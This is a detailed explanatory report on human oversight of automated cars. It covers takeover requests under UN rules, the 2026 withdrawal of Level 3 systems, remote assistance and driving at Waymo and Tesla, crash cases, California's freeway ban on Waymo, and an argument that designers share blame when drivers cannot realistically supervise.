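While the car drives, it must keep checking that somebody could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver immediately, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning goes on for 15 seconds.

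These checks are much looser than Level 2 monitoring. A driver who blinks and moves occasionally can read for an hour and still pass them all.

The other requests come from events on the road or faults in the car. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must make the request as soon as it detects roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or any fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

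The table shows what happens if nobody responds to the takeover request, assuming the car holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use for this kind of stop.

| Time since the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration; shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens |
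| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | Starts its stopping manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s | 524 m | Stands still |

The car must keep driving until the stopping manoeuvre begins, though it may slow down. After the manoeuvre, the driver can't switch the system back on without restarting the car.

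After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, without waiting the ten seconds. The regulation's examples include a loss of power, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. These failures also make the car harder for a human to drive.

Shutting off the car's own screens removes one distraction, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a book. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers with a handheld device took over more than a second later on average.

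### How the driver takes over

A driver can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking whether the driver is looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task.

If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering and issues a takeover request, so that it isn't left unsteered. The off switch must also resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the driver must have control of the steering when using it. NHTSA linked 111 Tesla crashes to drivers accidentally turning off Autosteer, a mistake these rules address.

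Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch to Level 2 by continuing to steer or hold its speed. It may withdraw its steering support gradually, and automatic emergency braking must stay on. The driver therefore keeps some protection in the seconds after a takeover, when Wang and Zhou found that the danger often peaks.

### Sudden danger

Giving the driver ten seconds to take over doesn't help if another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, so the regulation also requires an emergency manoeuvre that the car carries out without waiting for the driver. It applies when braking at less than 5 m/s² wouldn't avoid a collision. The car may then brake as hard as it can, swerve, or do both. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay switching it off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore any driver input that would itself cause a collision.

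Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane, at any speed at which it operates. This gives the driver an easier job than most experiments do. Gold and colleagues left some participants 167 metres to avoid a crash themselves. A car braking at 5 m/s² from their speed of 120 km/h stops in 111 metres, so a car that met the regulation would have had to stop on its own.

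If the driver hasn't taken over within ten seconds, the car starts to stop, so a driver who needs twelve should find it slowing down with its hazard lights on. As long as the system has noticed the problem, measured takeover times are therefore a better guide to how often these cars will stop unnecessarily than to how often they will hit something.

### The fallback user in the 2026 regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle rules forum adopted a broader regulation, which covers automated driving with and without a person to fall back on. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation came ten years after predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, it will take effect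 at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new regulation calls the person who must respond a "fallback user". *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the automotive security company Autocrypt, explains that the regulation separates features that need such a person from those that don't. A feature that needs one must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe and controlled state. The readiness check still seems to involve gaze, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late correction to a clause about whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving.

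In outline this resembles Regulation 157. The larger change is in how manufacturers prove that their designs work. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new rules rely more on a safety case, monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Disputes over whether drivers get enough time to take over may therefore move from the regulation into documents the public rarely sees.

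### The cars

Honda was the first carmaker to offer takeover on request in a production car. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with Traffic Jam Pilot, which drove the car in congested expressway traffic. While the system was driving, the driver could watch television or a film on the navigation screen.

Honda had approval under Japan's national rules. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first maker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, and it sold its Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* reports that drivers using the BMW system could read email in slow motorway traffic.

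In December 2025, China's industry ministry issued its first two Level 3 permits, for Changan's Deepal saloon and BAIC's Arcfox saloon. Designated companies operate the cars on specified roads, so the permits are closer to a trial than to a product launch.

| System | Available from | Top speed | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | March 2021, Japan | 50 km/h | Congested expressways |
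| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, German version | May 2022 | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Motorways, at first only in dense traffic |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, American version | 2023 | 64 km/h | Approved motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 | 60 km/h | Motorways, mostly in queues |
| Changan Deepal | December 2025, by permit | 50 km/h | Congested expressways in Chongqing |
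| BAIC Arcfox | December 2025, by permit | 80 km/h | Expressways in Beijing |

None of these systems operates at speeds near the 130 km/h that UN rules have allowed since 2023, and most work only in traffic jams.

### The retreat of 2026

In 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, declared its own Level 3 system ready for use in February 2025. It then shelved the system before any customer could buy it, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

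The makers mostly give financial reasons. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cites weak demand. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* adds that BMW called the system expensive to develop and to get through regulation. Earlier reports cited by 凤凰网 attributed the Stellantis decision to cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, while the company said the technology remained available. Mercedes-Benz technology chief Jörg Burzer told journalists that Drive Pilot had come too early. Auto.cz links this to conditions so narrow that customers got little benefit from the system.

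Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. For someone who spent two hours a week in suitable traffic, the annual fee alone would have cost about $24 for each hour of looking away from the road. Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

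None of these makers has said that drivers failed to take over, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that the mode is unsafe. But a maker worried about handovers would have little reason to say so publicly.

BMW's replacement costs €1,450, compared with €6,000 for the earlier system. It steers at up to 130 km/h while the driver keeps their hands off the wheel and watches the road, and the driver can confirm a lane change with a glance. Mercedes-Benz is likewise promoting a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Both makers have replaced a system that let drivers look away at low speed with one that requires their attention at high speed, even though experiments and crash investigations show that drivers of such cars struggle to stay attentive. The change makes commercial sense because the new systems work on far more of a typical trip, but it makes the driver's job harder.

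BMW is still developing Level 3. Mercedes-Benz plans a Level 3 version that works at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has set no date for it. The company expects Level 4 in its private cars only after 2030.

### Whether to skip this mode

Some companies decided against takeover on request long before 2026. In 2013 Google gave employees a prototype that drove itself on motorways, on condition that they watched the road. John Krafcik, then head of the project's successor, Waymo, said in 2017 that cameras had caught some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones. This was a failure of supervision, because the employees were supposed to be watching. But the company reasoned that people who had lost track of the traffic would also struggle to resume driving when asked, so it stopped working on cars that hand control back and concentrated on ones that never need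 to.

Ford, too, said in 2017 that it would skip Level 3, but in January 2026 it announced an eyes-off system for 2028.

Critics argue that Level 3 encourages people to disengage and then relies on them to re-engage quickly. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* adds that the car must drive safely for several more seconds in a situation it has just flagged as too difficult, and quotes an expert who thinks the "juice isn't worth the squeeze". The same article puts the cost of developing a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of Level 2.

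Defenders of takeover on request reply that a slow driver is an inconvenience rather than a danger, because the car keeps driving during the request and stops itself if the driver doesn't respond. Regulation 157 requires the car to do both. The strength of this argument depends on what has gone wrong.

Stopping in a motorway lane adds little danger when traffic is queuing at walking pace, but it can be fatal at higher speeds. In San Antonio, a Ford on BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h and killed its driver. The regulation therefore permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while coming to a stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. On the way to the shoulder, the car may pull in half a second ahead of a vehicle behind, compared with a full second in an ordinary lane change.

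But a car that can change lanes may still have no free lane or hard shoulder to move into. If so, or if the failure has disabled its rear-facing sensors, it may have to stop where it is. Its hazard lights help drivers who are looking, but they may do nothing for a Level 2 car whose cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at speed and whose driver is reading a map. The defenders' argument therefore holds for the stopped car's own driver, but less well for everyone behind.

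If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h immediately after passing the availability checks, the car might not detect it for 30 seconds. It could then warn the driver for another 15 seconds, issue a takeover request, wait 10 seconds and brake for 9, stopping after 64 seconds and a little over two kilometres. Cameras that track eye closure could shorten this considerably. Either way, the car keeps driving competently until it stops, so a driver who sleeps through every alarm should come to no harm unless something else fails at the same time or the car stops in a bad place.

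A driver who wakes up to a takeover request may be in more danger than one who stays asleep, because the car is designed to stop if nobody responds. If a vibrating seat startles the driver into grabbing the wheel and staring at the road, they have met the conditions for taking over, and the car hands them control at motorway speed. A camera can confirm where their eyes point but not whether they know which lane they are in. A designer could require a longer period of attentive driving posture before the car releases control, but an alert driver in a hurry would then have to wait as well.

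The defenders' reply assumes that the car detects the problem. In the stalled lorry scenario it doesn't, so neither the ten-second takeover period nor the emergency manoeuvre starts. The regulation requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, and to check itself constantly for faults. But a self-check detects a broken sensor more easily than it detects a mistake in how the car interprets data from a working sensor.

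According to the UN's rules for Level 2, as published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can "by definition" manage everything reasonably expected within its operational design domain. The definition doesn't guarantee that a particular car can do this, and manufacturers try to achieve it by combining several kinds of sensor that are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a large part of why Level 3 is expensive. Drive Pilot combined cameras, radar, ultrasound and lidar, whereas its Level 2 replacement has no lidar.

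This last weakness is serious, but it isn't unique to Level 3. A driverless taxi that misreads the lorry also hits it. An attentive driver in a Level 2 car would have a chance of avoiding it, though 28 percent of the drivers in the Volvo experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. The Level 3 driver adds almost nothing in failures of this kind, so the system has to be about as good at seeing and interpreting the road as a Level 4 system in the same conditions. The driver mainly saves the manufacturer the work of getting the car out of the way afterwards.

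The mode is therefore easiest to justify in slow traffic, where the car can brake to a halt within a few metres and stopping in its lane is nearly harmless. But customers were least willing to pay for it for use in such traffic. They would value it much more at 130 km/h, where it would also depend much more on the car finding a safe place to stop.

### The missing crash record

There is very little public evidence on how often Level 3 cars crash. Few people bought the systems, which worked on few roads and mostly at speeds where a collision damages the cars but rarely leads to an investigation. The fatal crashes that the NTSB examined involved a test car in Tempe and Level 2 systems in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

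Even a spotless record would prove little at this scale. If a fleet covers $N$ kilometres without a crash, and its true crash rate is $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of that happening is $e^{-\lambda N}$. This falls to 5 percent when $\lambda N$ is about 3, so a clean record rules out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only rates above

$$\lambda = \frac{3}{N}$$

A maker would need three million kilometres without a crash to show that its system crashes less than once per million kilometres. If 1,000 owners each used the system for 10 km of queues a week, they would cover about half a million kilometres a year. Reaching three million would take nearly six years, which is longer than Mercedes-Benz or BMW offered their systems before withdrawing them.

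Takeover requests are far more common than crashes, so they could provide evidence much faster. Regulation 157 already requires each car to record interactions between the system and the driver. If manufacturers collected and published counts of the requests that drivers answered late, answered badly or slept through, researchers would have direct evidence on the main disagreement about Level 3.

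## Optional intervention in driverless vehicles

People can still intervene in a Level 4 vehicle's operation, although its safety isn't meant to depend on them. A passenger can request a stop, a remote employee can send the vehicle guidance or sometimes steer it, a crew can retrieve it, and the operator or a regulator can take the fleet off the road.

| Intervention | Who starts it | How long it takes | Does safety depend on it? |
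|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | A passenger | As long as the car needs to find a place to stop | No |
| Remote advice | Usually the vehicle, by asking | Seconds at Waymo | Not by design, though bad advice can create a danger |
| Remote stop command | A remote worker, often after a call from police or firefighters | In California, up to 30 seconds for the company to respond, plus the time to act | Not for avoiding collisions, but it can matter to people working around the car |
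| Remote driving | A remote worker, once the car has almost stopped | Until the car is out of the way | Yes, while it lasts |
| Roadside crew | The company | As long as the drive to the car takes | Rarely for the passengers, but it can for an ambulance stuck behind the car |
| Fleet-wide halt | The company or a regulator | Hours to months | Yes, if every car has the same fault |

Remote driving does not fit the definition of optional intervention well, because a human is steering and braking. This makes it a short period of human driving within an otherwise driverless trip.

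### Stopping or moving a driverless car

When a passenger presses the stop button in a Waymo car, the car looks for a suitable place to pull over and stops there. This is sensible, because a passenger who could stop the car abruptly in a fast lane might cause a crash. But it makes the button almost useless in the last seconds before a collision.

Passengers may still be the first to notice that something is wrong. In May 2026, a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone, and police chased it. Slade recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A stop button gives passengers who notice a hazard some power to act, although stopping among construction vehicles is dangerous too. When the car is driving empty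 between rides, there is no passenger to press it.

A remote stop command is mainly useful to emergency workers, for example when a driverless car is about to roll over a fire hose. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies to give a remote operator the means to immobilise a vehicle. The law also requires them to let emergency officials move the vehicle. The remote operator may not know about the hose until somebody calls, so the time needed to stop the car includes the time needed to make that call.

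If remote staff can't resolve a problem, somebody has to go to the car. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told the Senate that its vehicle then stays in a minimal risk condition and that the company may send nearby field staff. Conklin (2026) wrote on behalf of California's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that state law did not require companies to help at the scene, which could leave the job to local police and firefighters.

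### The Senate inquiry

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent seven companies 14 questions each. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that the company used remote staff overseas. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March.

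The table combines those findings with the companies' letters. The delays are one-way, either from the vehicle to the worker or from the worker to the vehicle.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Network delay | Do all staff hold a US driving licence? | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Yes | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Yes | Michigan |
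| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Yes, except a few who cannot get one because of a disability | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Yes | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not disclosed | Yes, held for at least three years | Texas and California |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph (3 km/h) tool for clearing a lane | 150 ms in the United States, 250 ms abroad | No; staff in the Philippines need a local one | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
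| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Yes | United States |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff help. May Mobility replied that companies count such sessions differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of the system, because the vehicle resolves most of them itself. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would have addressed Waymo's reasonable objection to a raw count, but no company provided that figure.

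Motional came closest to reporting how often its cars request remote help. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6 percent did. This suggests that the cars became better at avoiding such obstacles. But Motional didn't give the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show whether the cars request help less often.

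The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was especially critical of Waymo for employing about half its remote staff in the Philippines without requiring them to have a US licence. Waymo says that it trains them on local road rules, retrains everyone every six months and has a senior team in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies. The senator's staff also asked whether the worker in the Austin school bus case had a US licence. That worker was in Michigan, so the overseas policy probably doesn't explain the mistake.

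According to the letters, staff at Waymo and Tesla wait in a queue for requests, so unlike Level 2 drivers, they don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours. Fatigue is still possible. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Neither company offered evidence on how its schedule affects mistakes.

### The case that advice is not driving

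The companies distinguish remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice, from remote driving. They say the onboard system does the driving, can reject a suggestion and can cope without an answer. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its remote staff don't have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Waymo made the same point about its requests, which it did not design for collision avoidance.

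Waymo also cited an outside audit from 2025, in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its remote centres and confirmed that the work met an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its remote staff don't drive the vehicles. It is weaker evidence that their advice is safe, because a worker can meet the definition and still give a wrong answer.

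Markey's office noted that several companies program their vehicles to stop if the connection drops or becomes too slow, and took this as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely human information. Motional describes the same behaviour as a precaution. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a car that pulls over when it loses contact doesn't need a human to avoid an immediate collision but may need one to finish the trip. Until then, a car stopped in the wrong place endangers or delays other people.

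The companies are right that advising a vehicle is different from driving it, but an adviser can still affect safety, as the Austin school bus case showed.

Waymo's lane-clearing tool is harder to classify. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic. Waymo doesn't call this remote driving, but the worker decides when the car moves and roughly where it goes. In February 2026 the company said it had used the tool only in training.

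### Why network delay matters

At 16 km/h, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car moves about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver therefore sees the car more than a metre behind its real position. The command to brake then takes time to travel back, so the network delays the response twice. If each trip takes $t_n$ and the driver reacts in $t_r$, a car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at $a$ stops after

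$$d = v\,(t_r + 2t_n) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table uses a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s². These values are illustrative because Tesla has not published its own.

| Speed | Distance added by the network | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 16 km/h | 2.2 m | 8.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 35 m |
| 110 km/h | 15 m | 113 m |

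A low speed limit keeps the added distance small, but two metres is still a lot when a driver has to edge a car around a barrier. Delay also makes steering difficult because the driver turns the wheel, sees no effect yet, turns it too far, and then has to correct.

Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive remotely at up to 16 km/h, gave no delay figures. It said that the system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, and that staff can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less.

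Network delay matters much less when a remote worker is giving advice, because looking at the scene and choosing an answer takes far longer than transmission. The scene can change completely in those seconds, wherever the worker sits, so the vehicle's own check just before it moves is a more important safeguard than a faster connection. No federal standard or published research has established how much delay is too much for remote assistance.

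### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. This safety monitor could stop the car but could not easily reach the steering wheel. In September 2025 Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that used motorways, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee aboard.

In its letter to Markey, Tesla called the Austin service "fully autonomous" from the start. But if a monitor's job is to watch the road and stop the car when it makes a mistake, the car is supervised, whichever seat the monitor uses. A monitor in the passenger seat must pay constant attention, like a Level 2 driver, but has less control, because the only quick response available is to stop the car. Tesla has published little about what it told its monitors to do, so it is hard to tell how much the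 service relied on them.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The vehicles have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). An employee riding in one therefore could not take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards.

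Remote drivers have caused some of the reported crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin, neither with passengers aboard:

- In July 2025, a monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the speed, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence.
- In January 2026, a remote operator took control and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph (14 km/h).

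Engadget reports that the monitor was behind the wheel both times, although early monitors normally rode in the passenger seat. In either seat, an employee was in the car and did not prevent the crash. Once monitors have asked for help, they have reason to expect the remote driver to know what to do, much as the Volvo test drivers expected their car to brake. At 14 km/h the car covers about four metres a second, so a monitor who waits to see whether the remote driver will stop soon has too little room to stop the car.

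The January crash happened at a speed below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described two months later. Such a limit makes mistakes less damaging but doesn't prevent them.

Another Tesla filing that became public in July 2026 was formally classified as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The operator had steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing only minor damage, according to the German report *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026). In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of Tesla, later counted five crash reports in which remote operators had intervened, but nobody has independently confirmed that count. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so even a confirmed count wouldn't show how risky remote driving is.

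### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

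The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), mentions a remote agent only after the impact. The agent, in Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

That agent might not have been able to prevent the collision even while watching the car's cameras. With Waymo's median delay of 150 milliseconds each way and a one-second reaction time, the car would have travelled 9.9 metres before it began to brake and another 4 metres while stopping. The girl would have had to be visible from about 14 metres away, and a child who steps out from behind an SUV can appear much closer than that.

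A remote worker can do even less on a faster road. If a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is two seconds from a crash, 1.3 seconds pass before the brakes come on, even when the worker is already watching the right camera. Braking hard for the remaining 0.7 seconds slows the vehicle only to about 32 km/h before impact.

Such a worker is also unlikely to be watching, because Waymo has far fewer agents than cars and the agents don't monitor cars between requests. Hiring thousands of people to watch would turn optional intervention into remote supervision. Those people would face the same long, uneventful watch as Level 2 drivers, and would also have to deal with a network delay.

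People can contribute more once the car has stopped. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed still. If the car had been required to wait for a person to check the scene, a remote worker would have had time to help. Such a rule requires human approval for a single manoeuvre, which is useful here because waiting is safer than moving.

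### Rules for remote staff

California has some of the most detailed American rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new ones on 28 April 2026, which FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* says treat remote drivers separately from remote assistants. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules:

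- set licensing and training standards for remote staff, along with permit requirements
- require companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds
- let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles, and give companies two minutes to direct their fleets out of it.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so a closure can keep most of a fleet away from a fire but may come too late for a car already turning into the street.

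Companies must also report when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it away, on site or remotely. They must state how long the stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency workers, and whether several of their vehicles became stuck at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. The reports should show how often advice from remote staff fails to get a vehicle moving, but they leave out the requests that the staff resolve.

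Another law, SB 1246, fills part of the gap at the roadside. The version sent to the governor requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a US licence (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law strengthens operators' support duties from 2028 and permits fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) also reports the 30-minute threshold. Half an hour is far too long to delay a fire engine, but the threshold gives companies a reason to keep crews close enough to reach a stuck car in that time.

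In March 2026, Senator Ed Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill covering the location and qualifications of staff, network delay and reporting. Zoox was already operating under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for that company alone.

### The November 2026 freeway order

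Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By June 2026, its cars had been involved in 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

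On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

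California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them, including those outside California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

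Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a company's permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate with Cruise for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV's new rules let it restrict driving on a particular type of road, so it could stop freeway driving without ending the whole service. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed this, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

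This kind of control suits driverless fleets because their cars run the same software and can repeat the same mistake. Three cars misread a row of cones at Burlingame, whereas if one human driver had misread them, the next might well have read them correctly. A single decision can prevent that mistake on every freeway at once, which a remote worker answering individual requests could not do.

The drawback is that somebody has to notice the pattern first. Waymo's fleet covers about 6.4 million kilometres a week. If a fault caused one incident per million kilometres, a person driving 15,000 km a year would have one about every 67 years, but the fleet would have nearly one a day. A halt after six days would come too late to prevent five or six incidents, so waiting for a pattern would be a terrible way to find a fault that kills people.

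The DMV's order counts as oversight of Waymo's decision to use freeways, not of any car's driving. It came five days after the officer on Interstate 280 had to intervene with his own vehicle. Under the four conditions for useful oversight, the DMV had the power to change what happened next and enough time to use it, but its information came from past incidents.

A halt also helps only while it lasts, unless the company corrects the fault. The November incidents followed a pause, a recall and a restart, so whatever Waymo changed over the summer was not enough. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so that driving is supervised again.

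## Who is responsible when human oversight fails

If a Waymo test specialist fails to stop a car from entering a closed lane, people could blame the specialist for missing the mistake or Waymo for relying on someone to catch it. They could likewise blame a Level 2 driver or the carmaker. The evidence on attention matters because it seems unfair to blame people for failing at something they could not do.

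### An argument for blaming the designer

That thought leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing to oversee a vehicle only if they could have done it.
2. Some modes of oversight require what most people cannot do.
3. Anyone who gives people a safety task that they cannot do is at least partly to blame when they fail.
4. In those modes, therefore, at least part of the blame belongs to whoever designed the human's role.

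Without the premise about setting impossible tasks, the argument would show only that the driver is blameless. Some accidents are nobody's fault.

People still blame someone who was unable to act if that person caused the inability. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but nobody accepts that as an excuse, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive. A carmaker can similarly argue that the manual told drivers to keep watching while using a Level 2 system, that they accepted this duty by switching it on, and that anyone who doubts their own attention can drive manually.

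How far a driver's acceptance of the duty to watch excuses the carmaker depends on what the driver knew when accepting it. Drunk drivers know what alcohol does, but Level 2 drivers may not know that they will get worse at watching within about 15 minutes, or that months of reliable braking will lead them to expect more of the system. In the Volvo test-track experiment, some drivers hit the obstacle even after classroom training on the system's limits. Acceptance also counts for less when an employee would be fired for refusing, and it can't bind pedestrians, who agreed to nothing. Still, an owner who notices their mind drifting and keeps using the system deserves some blame for that choice.

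Of the 76 Volvo drivers, 55 avoided the obstacle, so the claim that most people can't supervise is too strong. But most people can't catch every failure for years. If a driver catches 95 percent of failures, each independently of the others, the chance of catching 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so nearly two in three such drivers will miss at least one. Each miss may be a lapse that the driver could have avoided, but a design that is safe only if drivers never lapse still requires too much of them, so the driver and the designer can both be at fault for the same crash.

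Many failures are plain misuse, though. The Tempe operator was streaming a television show, and the driver in the Philadelphia crash had been drinking and was apparently holding a phone. Both could have put the phone down, so inability doesn't excuse them. The designer shares the blame in such cases only if the misuse was foreseeable and the designer could reasonably have done more to prevent it. Uber, for example, already filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The design may also encourage misuse, since a phone is more tempting in a car that steers itself.

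Carmakers object most to the idea that designers share the blame. In a court filing, Tesla (2025) argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while making many others safer, and that liability for those few would discourage makers from offering such features. The insurance studies of Nissan and BMW cars found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which weakens this argument. Even if a product is worth having overall, its maker can be to blame for one bad part of it, such as a hand sensor that an orange can fool. Makers also cannot easily plead ignorance, because Bainbridge published her warning about monitoring 35 years before the Tempe crash.

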